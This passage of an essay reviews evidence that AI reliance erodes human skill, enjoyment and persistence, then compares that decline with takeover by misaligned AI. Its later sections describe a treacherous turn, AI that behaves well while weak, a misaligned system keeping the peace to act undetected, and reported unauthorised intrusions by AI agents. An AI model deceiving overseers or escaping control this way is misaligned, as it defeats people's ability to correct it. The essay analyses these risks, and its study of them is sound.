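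Stuart Russell describes the same loop across generations in *Human Compatible* (2019). He estimates that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. This was necessary because written knowledge is useless until somebody understands it. Machines that can apply knowledge by themselves remove the practical reason for each generation to learn it, and Russell thinks the loss would be very hard to reverse. He expects the remedy to be cultural rather than technical, since people would have to value their own abilities enough to maintain them.

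However, machines that hold this knowledge could also teach it. A society that had forgotten surgery could learn it again if enough people were willing to study for ten years. The loss of a skill is therefore most likely to be permanent if people also lose the persistence to relearn it.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define human enfeeblement as people becoming physically or mentally weaker "as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems". They fear that weakened people and institutions would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. To notice a decline in time, they propose tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health with agreed-upon measures. Their list omits persistence, and people could start giving up sooner on difficult tasks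 without their numeracy scores falling.

Reliance on AI might make people perform worse without it, enjoy tasks less, or be less willing to try. One of these effects can occur without the others. A driver who depends on satellite navigation may get lost without it, but still enjoy driving as much as before and keep looking until she finds her way. Researchers have the most evidence about performance and the least about willingness to try.

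### Performance without the tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks using a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, was told to finish as fast as possible, and then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise machines. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

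How the developers used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86 per cent, while those who delegated everything finished fastest but averaged 39 per cent. But Shen and Tamkin divided the AI group of only 26 people into six patterns of use, an average of about four people per pattern. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, and curious ones might have learned more with any tool.

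A larger trial suggests that the tool's design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot solved 48 per cent more problems during practice than students without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and largely eliminated the harm to exam scores.

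Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first two, participants worked on fraction problems, and the AI group had a chatbot that had the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of these problems, while the comparison group solved 74 per cent.

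Much of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could easily pass that test. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they tested everyone's ability before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank, with the AI group scoring 71 per cent and the comparison group 77. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76 and 89 per cent. The harm is probably real but smaller than the first result suggests.

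*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025) is the most famous study in this field and one of the weakest. Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, in three sessions over several months. ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and most could not accurately quote the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, with only 18 people, former ChatGPT users wrote alone and still showed weaker connectivity than people who had written alone from the start. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt". The education researchers Vitomir Kovanović and Rebecca Marrone replied that the people who had always written alone had already practised this three times, whereas the former ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. Other critics objected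 to the study's small sample and its analysis of the recordings. Brain activity is also an indirect measure of skill, since an expert may need less effort than a beginner to write a better essay.

### Experienced doctors

The developers and students were learning something new, so those trials show people failing to gain a skill. Evidence that AI makes people lose skills they already have comes mainly from medicine.

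Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors in Poland with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Their clinics introduced software that marks possible growths during bowel examinations, and used it only on certain days. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it. A fall of six percentage points in such experienced doctors would be alarming if lost skill had caused it.

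The fall in detection rates may have had other causes. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The clinics with the highest detection rates before the software was introduced also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck.

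The examinations done with the software are another reason for doubt. In trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software usually raised detection by about eight percentage points. Yet in the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than before the software was introduced. If they had lost only their ability to work unaided, they should have done better with the software. Either the doctors had become less careful even when using it, or a change in patients or workload had lowered detection both with and without it.

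In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. A doctor who trusts software to spot growths may spend less effort on watching each frame and more on examining the whole bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this is dangerous only if hospitals let doctors lose the abilities they need when the software fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to suggest hypotheses rather than settle the question.

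A longer study, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without the software, as though they had learned from it where to look. Weaker doctors neither improved nor declined. The study covered one hospital, included no beginners, and was partly conducted by developers of the software, so it needs repeating elsewhere. Still, the case that AI makes experts lose skill is much weaker than the case that it can stop learners from acquiring it.

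Like the habit of working, skill could therefore seem secure until the people who had acquired it without machines retired.

### Enjoyment

Fortune (2025) reports on four experiments by Wu and colleagues with about 3,500 people. Some used ChatGPT for a first task, such as writing a performance review, and then did a different task without it, while others did both tasks without it. When the ChatGPT users stopped using it, their intrinsic motivation (their wish to do a task for its own sake) fell by 11 per cent and their boredom rose by 20 per cent. Wu and colleagues think that people felt disconnected from work they did not fully control. According to Shen and Tamkin, the improvement in the quality of people's work also disappeared once they worked alone.

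These are people's own ratings, taken soon after an easier task, so the effect may come partly from the contrast between the two tasks. Boredom is also different from giving up, since people often finish tasks they find dull, such as tax returns.

The effect of AI also depends on which part of a task it leaves to people. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that people who were only passive in the early creative stages of a task could be less satisfied and produce worse work. It suggests that the best writers may suffer most. Like the mathematicians, they had more to lose when a machine took over the work they were good at.

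Other research finds that AI can make people more motivated. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and experiments in which university students were more motivated with AI than with conventional teaching. A student who gets immediate help when she is stuck may feel more capable and find the subject more interesting.

These results can all be true because they describe motivation under different conditions. The students still had their AI, whereas Wu and colleagues asked people about working once they no longer had it. Motivation with AI is more relevant to everyday life under AI-managed peace, when people would normally keep access to it. How motivated they are without it would matter if they wanted to take control back from the machines, or had to because the machines had broken down.

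### Willingness to try

The experiments by Liu and colleagues are among the few to measure persistence directly. They counted how often participants chose to skip problems after the chatbot was removed. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20 per cent of problems and the comparison group 11 per cent, though the flawed exclusions affect these figures too. In the reading experiment, the AI group skipped 8 per cent and the comparison group 1 per cent.

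In the second experiment, the largest and best designed of the three, the figures were 10 per cent and 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. But the experiment was likely to miss such a small effect, because it had only about 290 people in each group and would have needed more than 1,000 to detect a three-point difference four times out of five. Averaging the second and third experiments, with more weight for the larger one, gives an increase in skipping of about 0.17 standard deviations and a fall in performance of about 0.25. Both effects are small, but they followed only a few minutes of help.

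It is unclear whether these people had become less persistent. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation that does not depend on ability, but people who have practised less find a problem harder and so have more reason to skip it. The loop, in which lower skill leads to less effort, would produce this result even if people's patience had not changed. Some may also have skipped problems because they were annoyed that the chatbot was no longer available.

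In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later skipped 13 per cent of problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5 per cent. This seems to support the idea of an AI that gives hints, but people chose how to use the chatbot, which can skew the results. People who ignored it, for example, solved 89 per cent of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77 per cent, although neither group had received any help. Those who ignored the chatbot were probably keener or more able to begin with, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints.

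Participants knew that their pay did not depend on their answers, so they had almost nothing at stake. People at level 4 could similarly stop without practical consequences. But drive concerns long projects, and skipping a fraction problem in an online experiment is very weak evidence about whether someone would give up on writing a novel.

### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Experiments show what can happen when researchers give people a tool, but not how people use one at home. *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, using AI to classify them. It mainly examined whether a conversation could distort someone's beliefs or values or lead them to act against those values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in about 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations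 a day would include about 76,000 such cases.

Some of the conversations seem to show the loop happening. Users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent the chatbot's words almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next message. The chatbot also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted sending messages that did not sound like them. According to the care-based account of enfeeblement, people learn to care by handling situations like these themselves, and these users were leaving some of that to the chatbot.

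*Who's in Charge?* examined single conversations rather than following people over time, so it cannot show whether anyone got worse at writing such messages. It also treats a lost skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their own values. The fishing crew who can no longer steer by the stars still decide where to fish, but someone who can no longer tell what she wants to say to her partner has lost a skill that affects whether her actions are her own.

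Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe problems became more common in the conversations that users rated. The cause is unknown, and the increase may only reflect a change in who gave ratings. Users rated conversations with these problems more favourably than average, so a company that relied on ratings to improve its chatbot might strengthen the loop while its customers became more satisfied.

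### From minutes to generations

Most of the experiments lasted less than an hour, and the longest study of doctors lasted three years. The fear about AI-managed peace concerns people who have had capable machines all their lives, and whose parents had them too. Small effects could add up over that time, but they could also fade as people learned when to rely on a machine and when to practise. In the student example, the outcome depends on whether she starts just above or just below her limit, so a trial that measured only her first few problems could not predict how she would do on the last one.

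Trends across a whole population are just as hard to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a difference in how two cohorts practised that is consistent with AI use, but could not show that AI caused it. The OECD's survey of adult skills found that literacy had stagnated or fallen in most participating countries over roughly the decade before 2023. Chatbots can hardly explain this, since almost no one had one for most of that time. If literacy keeps falling, researchers will need to compare the decline with the earlier trend before attributing it to AI.

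A better trial would follow school classes for several years, with some chosen at random to use an AI that gives answers, some an AI that gives hints, and some no AI. The pupils would take a test without AI every term and another after a summer without it, to show whether any harm lasts. To separate persistence from skill, researchers could give each pupil problems matched to her ability, so that she had an even chance of solving them, and record how long she worked before giving up.

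Hospitals could collect similar evidence about experts. Van de Sande and colleagues want them to audit doctors' results with and without AI separately, and to schedule practice with the software switched off. That practice would also show how quickly a lost skill returns, which matters as much as how quickly it fades. Dependence on the software would be much less dangerous if doctors recovered in a week than if they needed five years of retraining.

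Governments could carry out Critch and Krueger's proposal across whole populations by giving each generation the same tests at the same age, without AI. They could add persistence to the list and count how many people finish long voluntary projects, such as learning an instrument or restoring a boat. Starting sooner would be better, because people who grew up without AI are the natural comparison group and there will be fewer of them every year. Communities that refuse AI could not fully replace them, since people who choose a harder life probably differ from everyone else in how much they like effort.

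Some effects will take decades to appear, however good the measurements are. A child who started school in 2023, just after the first popular chatbots arrived, will be about 33 in 2050. Until then, few children will have parents and teachers who grew up with AI.

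## How the danger compares with AI that pursues harmful aims

Many people who study catastrophic risk worry much more about misaligned AI than about a loss of drive or purpose, because misaligned AI could kill everyone before a decline that takes decades had appeared. Others reply that a permanent decline could waste much of the future even if nobody died. The two sides disagree about how likely each danger is, how much a comfortable but listless future would be worth, and whether people could recover from it.

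### The case for putting misaligned AI first

Yudkowsky once tried to describe an AI that would serve humanity's considered wishes, but he now expects AI companies to build a lethal one. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods. Engineers train such a system by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its aims themselves. A system that scores well in training may pursue something quite different once it has new options. Similarly, evolution gave people a taste for sweetness because sugary food supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

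According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that AI progress will not stop at the human level and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a system they have grown rather than designed. They conclude that such a system would have no reason to keep people alive. It might have some reason to remove them, since people use resources and could build a rival.

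Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers would have only one chance. When a bridge collapses, other engineers study the wreckage and build a better one, but nobody would be left to study a successful takeover. Critics reply that engineers can get plenty of practice on weaker systems. But the lessons might not carry over, because a weak system may behave well only because it could not take over.

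Unlike an extinct society, a listless one still contains people who could notice what has happened and try to change it. Preventing extinction keeps that possibility open, and efforts to prevent listlessness would be no help if everyone were dead. Misaligned AI also probably comes first, because AI-managed peace requires systems with good intent. Some people think a well-aligned system would not permit the decline at all.

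In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom estimated that if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, at least 10¹⁶ lives lay ahead. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or a hundred million. He proposed that people who want to help humanity should above all try to increase the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

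The same arithmetic applies to a decline that lasts as long as humanity does. If each of those 10¹⁶ lives lost a fifth of its value, the total loss would equal 2 × 10¹⁵ lives. A long future therefore makes both dangers matter more without changing which is larger. People who care only about those alive today have even more reason to put misaligned AI first. It could kill about eight billion people, while a slow decline would mostly affect people not yet born.

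### Catastrophes that people survive

Bostrom's rule covers more than extinction. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. He divides existential catastrophes into four classes:

- Human extinction.
- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is possible.
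- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but in a dismally and irreparably flawed way.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity in good condition and later ruins its prospects.

A listless peace could fall into one of two categories in Bostrom's classification of existential catastrophes, depending on whether AI systems kept inventing. If neither people nor AI systems invented anything more, it would be permanent stagnation. If AI systems kept inventing on behalf of people who had lost interest, technology would still mature, so the outcome could only be a flawed realisation. Both categories require a drastic loss, so a world in which life was a fifth less valuable than it might have been would not qualify. Bostrom also thinks that life under deep redundancy could be wonderful.

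The philosopher Toby Ord also counts some futures without extinction as existential catastrophes. In *The Precipice* (2020), he sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them. A few people may force one on everyone else. One may arise that nobody wants, as when competition pushes everyone towards it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Or most people may want one because they hold a mistaken moral view. His examples of this last kind include a world that gives up technological progress for good and one that never recognises some serious injustice.

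A managed peace that people approved of might be a dystopia of Ord's third kind, but calling it one requires a view of the good life that does not depend on their approval. Ord's estimates support the usual ranking, since he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk he considered.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in his "Better Futures" essays (2025) that survival alone secures little of the value the future could have. In one illustration, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but a surviving civilisation achieves only 10 per cent of the value it could, so the expected value is 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the surviving future as good as possible, with the same odds of survival, would raise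 it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much.

The result of that illustration depends mostly on the figure of 10 per cent. MacAskill defends a low figure by arguing that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly ideal. A rich, free and happy civilisation might still waste most of its potential through one moral mistake, such as mistreating conscious machines. This is a good reason to care about what kind of future people survive into, but not a reason to worry about the loss of drive or purpose in particular, because a society of passionate, hard-working people could make the same mistake.

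### Lock-in, speed and warning signs

Extinction is the clearest case of lock-in, while a decline in human drive lasts only as long as nobody reverses it. If each generation had a 20 per cent chance of reversing the decline, the chance that it would last ten generations would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If each had only a 1 per cent chance, the decline would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long.

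AI could make reversal much harder. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would let an institution pursue the same aims for millions of years or more. Past regimes often changed because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. An AI system need not die, and its keepers could check its current aims against stored copies. Our descendants may inherit a peacekeeper built this way and be unable to change it, which weakens the advice to prevent extinction now and leave everything else to them.

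Some researchers expect the danger from misaligned AI very soon. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or co-ordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers chose to speak out after a colleague had resigned in alarm, so their views are not a fair sample of the field.

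A decline would take longer. Level 4 requires machines that can replace people at everything, and forecasts of when that will happen depend heavily on how the question is asked. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on a survey of AI researchers, reports that their combined forecast gave an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Even after that, a generation or two might pass before people raised to work had died. The slower pace leaves more time to correct mistakes, though less if the early ones are locked in.

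The warning signs also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation, and in September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. These events are evidence that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes, but not that they would try to kill anyone. The most dangerous system might give no such warning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI co-operates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win.

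A decline in drive would leave more evidence than an AI's harmful aims, such as falling scores on tests taken without AI or fewer people finishing long projects. Getting anyone to act on that evidence would be difficult. People usually respond to an attack, but contented people may read a report on declining persistence and see nothing wrong, especially if they are much like their parents.

### A worked comparison

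A rough way to compare the two dangers is to multiply the likelihood of each by the share of the future's value it would destroy. Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover by misaligned AI is 10 per cent likely and would destroy everything of value. Its expected loss is then 10 per cent of the future's value.

Suppose AI-managed peace is 30 per cent likely, a lasting decline is 40 per cent likely within it, and the decline would destroy one fifth of the future's value. The expected loss is then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4 per cent, about a quarter of the 10 per cent expected loss from AI that pursues harmful aims. Peace followed by decline is the more likely outcome, at 12 per cent, but most of the future's value survives it. The two expected losses are equal only if the decline destroys 0.10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83 per cent, of that value. Few people who worry about lost purpose would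 say that a safe and healthy life without it has lost that much of its value.

Other changes can reverse the order too:

| Change to the invented figures | Expected loss from takeover | Expected loss from decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2.4% |
| Takeover is only 2% likely | 2% | 2.4% |
| Decline destroys nine tenths of value | 10% | 10.8% |
| Peace is 90% likely, and decline within it 60% | 10% | 10.8% |
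| Decline lasts for only a tenth of the future | 10% | 0.24% |

The likelihood of takeover is the easiest figure to dispute. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave a median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites both figures.

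Using 0.38 per cent in the example makes decline about six times as serious as takeover. However, anyone who doubts that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone should probably also doubt that it could keep the peace everywhere. If the chance of managed peace fell in the same proportion, takeover would again be the more serious danger. Changing one figure at a time can therefore mislead, because several of the figures depend on the same beliefs about AI.

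MacAskill's argument does not change which loss is larger either. If a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of its possible value, both losses are a tenth as large relative to the best possible future. The loss from takeover is then 1 per cent of that value, and the loss from decline is 0.24 per cent. Both are small compared with the 90 per cent that a surviving civilisation would fail to achieve.

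### What peace would prevent

The comparison so far includes the harm of AI-managed peace but not the benefit. Suppose the prospect of such a peace lowers the overall chance of war ruining the future by 5 percentage points, and that ruin again means losing everything. The expected benefit is then 5 per cent, and subtracting the 2.4 per cent expected loss from decline leaves a net gain of 2.6 per cent.

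That result depends on what the 5 per cent means. Peace arrives in only 30 per cent of cases, so it can lower the overall risk by 5 points only if it removes a risk of about 17 per cent in those cases (5 ÷ 0.3). If the risk of ruin by war is instead 5 per cent in every case, peace lowers the overall risk by 1.5 points (0.3 × 5) and is a net loss of 0.9 points.

People deciding whether to accept a peacekeeper that already exists could ignore the 30 per cent. For them, the expected loss from decline is 40 per cent of one fifth, or 8 per cent. On these figures, accepting makes sense if war would otherwise have more than an 8 per cent chance of ruining the future.

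Ord's estimates suggest a lower risk than that, at least for one century. He thought about a tenth of all existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if the great powers were certain not to fight each other. Since he put the total risk at one in six, war contributes about 1.7 percentage points, including its indirect effects. At that level, peace is worth accepting only if decline would destroy less than about 4 per cent of the future's value (1.7 ÷ 0.4). But if the risk continued at 1.7 per cent per century, the total would reach about 8 per cent after five centuries, enough to make the two sides roughly equal.

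These calculations leave out wars that kill millions without ruining the future, which are the main reason most people want peace. They also assume a fixed design for the peacekeeper. If time limits, reserved fields or other safeguards reduced the chance of decline from 40 to 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 8 to 2 per cent, and a much smaller risk of war would justify accepting the peacekeeper.

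### What AI researchers worry about

Expert opinion might help replace the invented figures, but researchers have rarely surveyed experts about the two dangers in comparable ways. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. They asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The scenario in which near-full automation of work "makes people struggle to find meaning in their lives" received the fewest ratings of extreme concern.

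Of the eleven scenarios, two involved AI with the wrong goals. Ranked by extreme concern, a powerful system causing a catastrophe came seventh, and such systems reducing the human role in decisions came tenth, just above loss of meaning. Each scenario, including loss of meaning, deserved at least substantial concern according to more than 30 per cent of researchers. But the question did not separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be, and it covered only thirty years, which is too short for a decline that might take generations.

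AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, based on answers that 1,580 researchers had given in December 2024. Portfolio reports that 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 and 43 per cent for the two scenarios about wrong goals. The article gives no figure for loss of meaning. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier.

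That last question was about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A researcher who expected a benevolent AI to take over every important decision permanently could give a high estimate without expecting anyone to die. The figure therefore covers more than the danger of misaligned AI, and part of it may reflect fear of something like AI-managed peace.

Answers also varied with the wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how likely human extinction or disempowerment was as a result of an inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent when the question covered extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the survey might have been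 biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that every respondent who finished the survey considered such outcomes in two ways, and that all four versions of the question produced medians of at least 5 per cent.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median estimate of about 50 per cent before it began. The AI Impacts samples are much less self-selected, but only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey took part.

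In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London used an open question to ask more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, without suggesting any dangers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6 per cent of answers. Alignment and control accounted for 4.0 per cent and existential risk for 3.4 per cent, compared with 2.3 per cent for loss of skills and 1.0 per cent, or about 37 people, for loss of human agency or meaning.

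In these answers, more people named misaligned AI than quiet decline as their main worry, though neither was common. But a person who names only one worry may have others nearly as strong. For example, a researcher who thinks extinction is 10 per cent likely might still name fraud because it is already happening. The categories also overlap, since someone who named "disempowerment" might have meant either danger.

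For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave misaligned AI a 17 per cent chance of doing so if governments and companies continued as they were, and 9 per cent if they took practical precautions. Over-reliance on AI, a category that includes unsafe use, ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but twentieth by severity.

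The low severity rating may partly reflect the rating scale. Saeri and colleagues defined ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy, but none of them was loss of skill, drive or purpose. They acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the threshold than a gradual social change doing so. Five years is also far too short for the decline that critics of AI-managed peace have in mind.

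### How each danger can worsen the other

All these comparisons treat the two dangers as separate, but a decline could make a takeover more likely. People who had lost the ability to find errors, the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, might not notice a peacekeeper's aims going wrong. Suppose that each year an update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the system a harmful aim, and that skilled inspectors catch nine in ten of these errors. The chance that one gets through in a century is about 1 per cent. If the inspectors have lost their skill and catch none, it is about 9.5 per cent. On these invented figures, losing the skill raises the risk of takeover by more than 8 percentage points, and that added risk may matter more than the lost skill itself.

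A misaligned AI might also keep the peace as long as peace served its aims. While it still needed people to build power stations and chip factories, it would have strong reason to keep them safe, well fed and trusting. People couldn't tell it from a well-intentioned AI by the absence of war alone. If they no longer expected to make important decisions, they would have little reason to check, which would give the AI more time to act undetected.

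Fear of misaligned AI could lead to the managed peace. Governments afraid of rogue systems might let one trusted AI monitor every large data centre and stop any rival AI from arising. That AI would then have much of the power needed to prevent wars. Thiel fears that people will accept a world state for this kind of reason. If governments built the AI in an emergency, they might give little thought to how a later generation could limit it. If rival states raced to build the first such AI, each would be tempted to skip the tests that might reveal harmful aims.

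Some safeguards against AI with harmful aims increase the danger that people will lose their drive and purpose. If nobody can reprogram an AI, a dictator can't give it harmful aims, but later generations can't make it do less either. An off switch helps with both dangers, because people could use it if the system turned hostile or took over too much of their lives. But whoever controlled the switch could threaten everyone else with a return to war.

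### Where effort would help most

The smaller danger can be the better one to work on next. If a research programme could reduce the chance of takeover by a hundredth, from 10 to 9.9 per cent, it would save 0.1 per cent of the future's expected value. If the same money spent on designing the peacekeeper's mandate could reduce the chance of decline within the peace by a tenth, from 40 to 36 per cent, it would save 0.3 × 0.04 × 0.2, or 0.24 per cent, more than twice as much. But if the research programme could reduce the chance of takeover by a twentieth, to 9.5 per cent, it would save 0.5 per cent and be the better choice.

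Work on misaligned AI has an advantage because the systems already exist. Engineers can test them, study how they work inside, and delay releasing those that fail. According to Portfolio, 72 per cent of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more research on AI safety. They agreed much less about whether to slow down, with 34 per cent saying that slower progress would make them most optimistic and another 34 per cent saying that faster progress would.

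Much of the work on decline has to wait because nobody can test an AI peacekeeper that does not exist. The exceptions are testing people's unaided abilities and setting the legal terms on which governments hand military decisions to AI systems. Governments can easily put an expiry date in the first agreement, but adding one after the armies have disbanded would be much harder.
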